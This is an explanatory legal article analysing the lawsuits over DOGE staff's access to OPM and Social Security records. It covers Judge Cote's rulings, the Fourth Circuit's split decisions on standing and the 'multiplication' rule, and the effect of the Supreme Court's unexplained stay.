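Judge Denise Cote ruled against OPM on June 9, 2025, three days after the Supreme Court suspended the SSA injunction. Cote's *Opinion and Order* (2025) drew partly on an internal audit that listed 20 people associated with DOGE who had received access between January 20 and March 6. Three were OPM's new leaders: Acting Director Charles Ezell, Chief Information Officer Gregory Hogan and Chief of Staff Amanda Scales. They obtained access for themselves and arranged it for others.

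Everyone on the list received administrative access to at least one system. Depending on the system, an administrator can change or delete any record, install new code, give other people access or erase activity logs. Hogan said that OPM's administrators could not "necessarily" do the most damaging of these things, but he did not say which administrators could. He testified that OPM could grant an expedited request for such access within minutes.

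Hogan also said, based on the audit, that most of the group had never logged in. If so, fewer people saw personal data, but it is harder to argue that the group needed the access for its work. The audit may also be incomplete. An earlier audit showed that six people had access to OPM's recruitment system, and the later one omitted this without explanation.

The government provided almost no information about ten of the 17 people below the leadership, because the audit showed no logins by them. Most of the other seven came from the technology industry, and at least four also worked for other agencies. Four were not on OPM's payroll. One of them, aged 21, was on SSA's payroll and also had an appointment at the Education Department. Two courts had identified another member of the group as a participant in workforce cuts at the U.S. Agency for International Development and the Consumer Financial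 Protection Bureau.

### The security practices OPM bypassed

OPM checked the seven recruits' fingerprints against criminal records before hiring them. It did not have to conduct full background investigations at that stage, because federal regulations exempt appointments of less than 180 days. But OPM gave the recruits administrative access, and organizations normally vet administrators to a high standard. It later made two of them permanent employees before completing their investigations in March.

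The *New York Times* reported in February that a 19-year-old recruit had been fired by a cybersecurity firm after a leak investigation. Cote did not assume the report was true, but she noted that OPM's records showed no further vetting of him after it appeared.

New OPM employees must complete cybersecurity and privacy training, normally through an online system with a quiz. The system was down for an update in January, so OPM sent the training as a document, waived the quiz and accepted emails from recruits saying they had understood it. Hogan and three of the seven sent their emails by January 20, before they received access. Federal policy requires agencies to test what users know, so the emails were a weak substitute for the quiz.

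Cote noted that federal standards required OPM to apply least privilege, a principle also in SSA's security policy, and separation of duties, which means that no one can make critical changes alone. Software developers can often work with anonymized data in a test system and leave administrators to install their changes. When the U.S. Digital Service helped OPM improve its recruitment software in 2020, only a small team had access. According to David Nesting, a former OPM technology official, the team could see only names and possibly email addresses.

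OPM had reason to be careful after its 2015 data breach. One of the hackers entered the network with a contractor's login and then obtained administrative credentials. The breach cost the government more than $500 million in repairs and identity protection.

Cote found that OPM had shown no credible need for the access it gave DOGE and had bypassed its own cybersecurity practices. She concluded that the plaintiffs were likely to succeed on their claims under the Privacy Act's restriction on disclosure and its requirement to maintain appropriate safeguards. The safeguards claim did not require proof that an outsider had stolen anything.

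The plaintiffs asked the judge to stop OPM from giving DOGE staff access to their data, make DOGE destroy its copies and require better security. She granted part of the request and set the injunction's scope in a later order. In *AFT v. Bessent*, a Maryland judge had restricted DOGE's access to OPM and Treasury records in March 2025, but the Fourth Circuit suspended that injunction two weeks later.

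### The 2026 ruling against OPM

On October 20, 2026, Cote granted the plaintiffs summary judgment. Trujillo reports that Cote found violations of both the disclosure restriction and the security duty.

Cote also found no support in the record for the claim that OPM had given DOGE such broad and rapid access because of modernization. The government had weakened that explanation in 2025 by telling her that ten of the DOGE staff did not mainly work on modernization and had not received access for that purpose. One of OPM's first projects after the inauguration was a system for emailing the whole federal workforce, which it used to send a resignation offer, but OPM's career staff had extracted the addresses.

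OPM's systems were outdated, and in 2023 the agency described them as a significant obstacle to its goals. But the need to modernize them does not show that doing so required administrative access to millions of people's records, or that OPM granted the access for that reason.

The government argued that the case was moot. As in the SSA case, DOGE staff had left, but it was unclear whether anyone had kept copies of the data. Cote ruled on the legality of the access and postponed a decision on the remedy.

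## Appeals: whether access alone justifies an emergency order

Hollander, Vargas and Cote all restricted DOGE's access before deciding their cases in full. On appeal, the government argued that access to a record, without misuse or publication, did not justify such an early order. The Fourth Circuit first considered that argument in *American Federation of Teachers v. Bessent* (*AFT*), the case about records at Treasury, OPM and the Education Department.

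### The teachers' union case

In *American Federation of Teachers v. Bessent* (2025), Judge Deborah Boardman of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland granted a preliminary injunction to six military veterans and five organizations with more than two million members. Her March 24, 2025 order barred the agencies from disclosing the plaintiffs' and members' personally identifiable information to DOGE staff. It covered Thomas Krause at Treasury but exempted OPM's top officials, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Federation of Teachers v. Bessent*. The government said the order protected everyone's data in practice.

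Boardman considered DOGE's access at least as intrusive as going through someone's wallet or bank records. She also found that the agencies' files did not show why DOGE staff needed the data, and that the government had tried to supply the reasons afterwards.

In *American Federation of Teachers v. Bessent* (2025), a three-judge panel of the Fourth Circuit voted 2–1 on April 7 to suspend the injunction. The full court had voted 8–7 against hearing the request in place of the panel. In *American Federation of Teachers v. Scott Bessent* (2025), the same panel set the injunction aside on August 12. Judge Julius Richardson wrote the August opinion, Judge Steven Agee joined it and Judge Robert King dissented.

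Richardson doubted that the plaintiffs had standing. They had compared their injury to intrusion upon seclusion, the common-law wrong of prying into someone's private affairs. He thought the harm in such cases comes from knowing that someone is snooping on you in particular. His examples included a reporter who confronts a hospital patient and a detective who watches a bedroom window for weeks. Each plaintiff's information was only "one row" in databases with millions of rows, and the complaint did not allege that anyone had examined a particular plaintiff's row. Other privacy wrongs protect sensitive information more directly, but they require public disclosure, which the plaintiffs had not alleged.

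### The multiplication argument

Richardson also made an argument about probability that could affect lawsuits of any kind. A plaintiff who must win on several separate issues is less likely to win the case than to win any one of them. He called this a "multiplicative problem" and illustrated it with a plaintiff who has a 75% chance on each of five independent issues:

0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.24

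The plaintiff is more likely than not to win each issue but has only about a 24% chance of winning the case, because the defendant needs to win just one issue. To have an even chance overall, the plaintiff would need about an 87% chance on each issue.

Richardson did not estimate the odds on the real issues in the case. By August he was relying on four of them, and besides standing he discussed:

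- **Final agency action.** Giving a few employees access to computer systems did not look much like the formal rules and orders that courts usually review under the APA.
- **Other remedies.** Since the Privacy Act provides only damages for unlawful disclosure, Congress might have meant to rule out an APA suit for a court order. Richardson acknowledged that footnotes in two earlier decisions suggested otherwise.
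- **Need.** He compared DOGE staff to a consultant whom a library hires to improve its operations. The consultant cannot say which records she needs until she has looked around.

He did not firmly decide any of these issues. He concluded only that the plaintiffs were unlikely to win on all of them together.

The library comparison is a reasonable answer to Hollander's demand for specific explanations, at least at the start of a project, but it is a less convincing defense of access to everyone's PII. A consultant might need to see how the borrower database works, but that does not mean she needs to know what each person has borrowed.

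Richardson's arithmetic is correct for independent issues, but legal issues often overlap. A judge who thinks DOGE staff had no need for the records may also be more likely to see their access as an offensive intrusion. Suppose a plaintiff has a 75% chance of winning each of two issues, but winning the first would raise the chance of winning the second to 90%. The chance of winning both is then about 68%, compared with 56% if the issues are independent.

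King accused the panel of inventing a heightened standard. In an October order in the same case, *American Federation of Teachers v. Bessent* (4th Cir. 2025), he warned that trial courts were already applying that standard. One court in Maryland had denied an injunction because the plaintiffs had not shown an "extremely high likelihood of success" on each issue. Another granted an injunction but said the standard had arguably risen. The *AFT* plaintiffs, who had asked the full court to rehear the case, argued that the rule rewarded defendants for raising as many issues as possible, however weak.

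### The Supreme Court's unexplained stay

The government had meanwhile appealed Hollander's injunction in the SSA case. The Social Security Administration's *Time-Sensitive Motion for Stay Pending Appeal and an Immediate Administrative Stay* (2025) relied on the stay the panel had granted in *AFT* less than two weeks earlier. The full Fourth Circuit considered the request and denied it by nine votes to six on April 30. Judge Toby Heytens, who had voted against a full-court hearing in *AFT*, wrote that the government had not convincingly explained how waiting would harm it.

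The Supreme Court granted the stay on June 6 in an unsigned order of less than two pages. The Court listed the four *Nken* factors, stated that they justified a stay, and allowed SSA "under the present circumstances" to give its DOGE Team access to the records "in order for those members to do their work". The stay was to last until the Fourth Circuit decided the appeal and the Supreme Court dealt with any request for further review.

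The justices did not explain how they applied the factors. They might have thought that the plaintiffs lacked standing, that the DOGE Team needed the records, or that any harm could be remedied later. The phrase about members doing "their work" resembles the Privacy Act's need exception, but the order does not mention the Act or find that the work required PII. It suspended the injunction without ruling that the access was lawful.

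Justice Elena Kagan voted to deny the stay without giving reasons. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissented. She argued that the government had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm without a stay, only that it did not want to wait. She also argued that it had not explained why the access Hollander's injunction already allowed was inadequate, or why the team needed more access immediately.

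The government replied that the injunction interfered with its work and imposed "inefficient" restrictions. Jackson answered that such complaints merely describe "what it means to be constrained by law". In her view, the Court was excusing the government from a requirement it imposed on everyone else.

In the *AFT* stay, Agee had offered a broader theory, writing that the government suffers irreparable harm whenever it cannot carry out the orders of its elected representatives. Under that theory, a court order blocking a presidential policy would be harm enough, and the government would not have to identify any practical harm from waiting. But the two Supreme Court decisions he cited concerned laws passed by state legislatures, whereas DOGE's access came from an executive order that required agencies to follow the law.

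### How the full Fourth Circuit divided

All 15 active judges of the Fourth Circuit heard the SSA appeal in September 2025 and decided it on April 10, 2026. The plaintiffs won on standing but lost their injunction:

| Question | Yes | No | Did not decide |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Did the plaintiffs probably have standing? | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Should the court reject the multiplication rule? | 9 | 6 | 0 |
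| Should it vacate the injunction? | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Did the Supreme Court's stay require it to do so? | 6 | 6 | 3 |

Heytens, Chief Judge Albert Diaz and Judge Pamela Harris cast the deciding votes. They joined King and five others on standing and the multiplication rule, but joined Richardson and five others in voting to vacate the injunction.

### Why access can be an injury

Heytens's majority opinion on standing relied on the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American common law. The Restatement defines intrusion upon seclusion as an intentional intrusion into someone's private affairs that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. The intruder does not have to publish or misuse anything. The Restatement's examples include opening someone's mail, searching a wallet and examining a bank account.

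The government argued that it made no difference which of its employees could open a file. Heytens responded with a hypothetical about a psychiatrist who asks a patient to record their darkest thoughts in a journal. The patient gives the journal to the psychiatrist, who passes it to the office janitor without permission, and the janitor reads it. Heytens thought the patient had plainly suffered an injury, even though the janitor and the psychiatrist worked in the same office.

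Heytens also rejected Richardson's reading of the tort. In four of the six relevant Restatement examples, nothing indicates that the victim knows about the intrusion. Someone can likewise commit trespass while the owner is away from home. Heytens accepted that the examples all involve one intruder and one victim, but saw no reason why invading the privacy of millions of people should injure each of them less.

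The government had compared the case to *TransUnion*, in which most of the plaintiffs lacked standing because a credit agency had not sent their inaccurate files to anyone else. Heytens replied that those plaintiffs had based their claim on defamation, which requires publication.

His account of the tort is closer to the Restatement's text than Richardson's is. The janitor example helps the plaintiffs less, because the janitor reads the journal, while the plaintiffs had challenged access without having to prove that anyone had read a particular member's file. The majority treated unauthorized access to sensitive information as an intrusion in itself. Richardson still thought general access to a huge database was different in kind from targeted snooping.

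The majority also assumed, as courts do when they assess standing, that the plaintiffs were right about the law. If the DOGE Team was entitled to the records, its members were not like the janitor. The ruling allows the plaintiffs to argue that the team was not entitled to them, but does not decide the question.

### Why the court rejected the multiplication rule

Heytens agreed that a case with many issues can be harder to win. But he doubted judges could usefully distinguish a 75% chance from one of 70% or 80%, especially on a new legal question. He also objected that the *AFT* panel had not explained what makes two issues "independent" or how a judge should handle issues that affect each other. The majority told trial courts to simply ask whether the plaintiff is likely to succeed.

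Richardson replied that dependence between the issues changes a plaintiff's odds, but that adding another issue the plaintiff must win can never improve them. He also said that he had never required judges to assign exact percentages.

Judge Marvin Quattlebaum, a former litigator, added that lawyers estimate odds all the time. He described a lawyer considering a case that might bring in $150,000 but would cost $65,000 to pursue. She might take it if her chance of winning were 90% but refuse it if her chance were 50%.

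The two sides disagreed more about what to require of plaintiffs than about mathematics. A judge can recognize that several uncertain issues weaken a case without demanding an "extremely high" chance of success on each one. The majority removed that demand, which had made the *AFT* ruling important to other lawsuits.

### Why the plaintiffs still lost the injunction

A preliminary injunction can only prevent future harm. Heytens thought the plaintiffs had not shown that they were likely to suffer irreparable harm during the lawsuit, for two main reasons:

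1. They could later seek damages under the Privacy Act, and they had barely explained why money would be inadequate.
2. If they won, Hollander could order DOGE staff to delete the data and anything derived from it. On the evidence she had in April 2025, only a small group within the government had received it.

He pointed out that three trial judges had denied injunctions in other DOGE cases for similar reasons, including in *Alliance for Retired Americans v. Bessent*. He also said the "elephant in the room" was that the Supreme Court's stay kept the injunction from protecting anyone, and that the Fourth Circuit had no power to change that.

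Only Diaz and Harris joined this part, so it is not an opinion of the court. Richardson's group agreed that the plaintiffs had not shown irreparable harm, and in his own short explanation he also mentioned damages and a later court order. But his group thought the Supreme Court's stay required the same result anyway.

*FAA v. Cooper* (2012) weakens the argument about damages. In that case, the Supreme Court held that "actual damages" under the Privacy Act do not include mental or emotional distress. If a DOGE staff member read someone's medical history without permission, that person might be distressed but have no financial loss to claim. A deletion order would be more useful, provided the court could find every copy, but the staff member could still remember what they had read.

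King's main objection was that Heytens excluded the government's corrections of January 2026 from the evidence. Heytens held that an appeals court must review an injunction on the evidence available when the trial judge issued it. King replied that many of the corrections concerned events before the injunction and so showed what the facts had been all along. He argued that ignoring them rewarded the government for giving Hollander false information.

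The plaintiffs had warned in 2025 that DOGE might misuse or leak the data. Hollander had rejected that risk as too speculative to count as irreparable harm, and the corrections supplied some of the evidence she lacked. King would have upheld the injunction, and he thought the court could also have returned the case to Hollander without deciding whether the injunction was justified. Heytens left the plaintiffs free to use the new evidence in the trial court, but by then they had lost the injunction.

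King also described a report by Charles Borges, then SSA's chief data officer. Borges alleged in August 2025 that DOGE staff had copied the Numident, SSA's master file, to a poorly protected cloud system after the Supreme Court's stay. The government said there was no evidence that anyone had compromised the data. Borges had said he could not check because he had no access to the system. King accepted that the court could not rely on the report, which concerned later events and was not in evidence.

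### Whether an unexplained stay binds lower courts

The judges also disagreed about how much the Supreme Court's stay had already decided. Richardson relied on *Trump v. Boyle*, a July 2025 order that let President Trump remove members of an independent agency while litigation continued. In *Boyle*, the Supreme Court said that its earlier interim order in *Trump v. Wilcox* "squarely controlled" the case. It added that such orders "are not conclusive as to the merits" but do "inform how a court should exercise its equitable discretion in like cases".

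Richardson reasoned that the Supreme Court could not have granted the SSA stay unless it thought the government would probably win this appeal. Because the Fourth Circuit was reviewing the same injunction on the same evidence, he thought its judges could cite the stay or find their own reason to vacate the injunction, but could not uphold it. The stay would not bind a court making a final decision on whether DOGE's access was lawful.

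Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson agreed, stressing that the Supreme Court had considered this very case. He did not claim that an interim order must always control a separate case with similar facts. He thought King and Judge James Wynn were coming too close to defying the Supreme Court.

Wynn accepted that the Fourth Circuit was bound by the stay's result, which was that the injunction could not operate during the appeal. But he saw no reasoning in the stay for lower courts to follow, and he argued that it could "inform" a judge's discretion without controlling it. The Supreme Court may also grant a stay partly because it expects to take the case and change the law, whereas lower courts must apply the law as it stands. Finally, a stay is supposed to give an appeals court time to reach a decision, and Wynn questioned the purpose of holding the appeal if the stay settled the result in advance. King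 agreed with most of this and added that the Supreme Court had relied on evidence that the government had since corrected.

*Boyle* gives Richardson considerable support, because the Supreme Court used its interim order in *Wilcox* to decide that case. But the *Wilcox* order gave some reasoning about the risk of harm to the government, and the SSA order gave none. The Fourth Circuit did not settle the question, since six judges took each side and three did not decide it.

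### What happened next

The April 2026 decision did not restore Boardman's injunction in *AFT*. The Fourth Circuit's *Temporary Stay of Mandate* (2025) had put the August 2025 ruling on hold when the plaintiffs asked for a rehearing, which the government opposed. The court later denied the rehearing and issued its mandate, the formal order that puts an appeal ruling into effect. Boardman's injunction therefore remained vacated, although the full court had rejected the panel's views on standing and probability. The panel's doubts about final agency action, other remedies and need survive, but Boardman can reach her own conclusions on those issues because the panel did not firmly decide them. As far as public reports show, nobody has asked the Supreme Court to review the Fourth Circuit's final decision in either case.

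The government has raised the question of privacy standing at the Supreme Court in *League of Women Voters v. DHS* (2026), a dispute over pooled Social Security data. A Supreme Court ruling on that question would bind courts nationwide, unlike the Fourth Circuit's, which binds only the federal courts in its five states.
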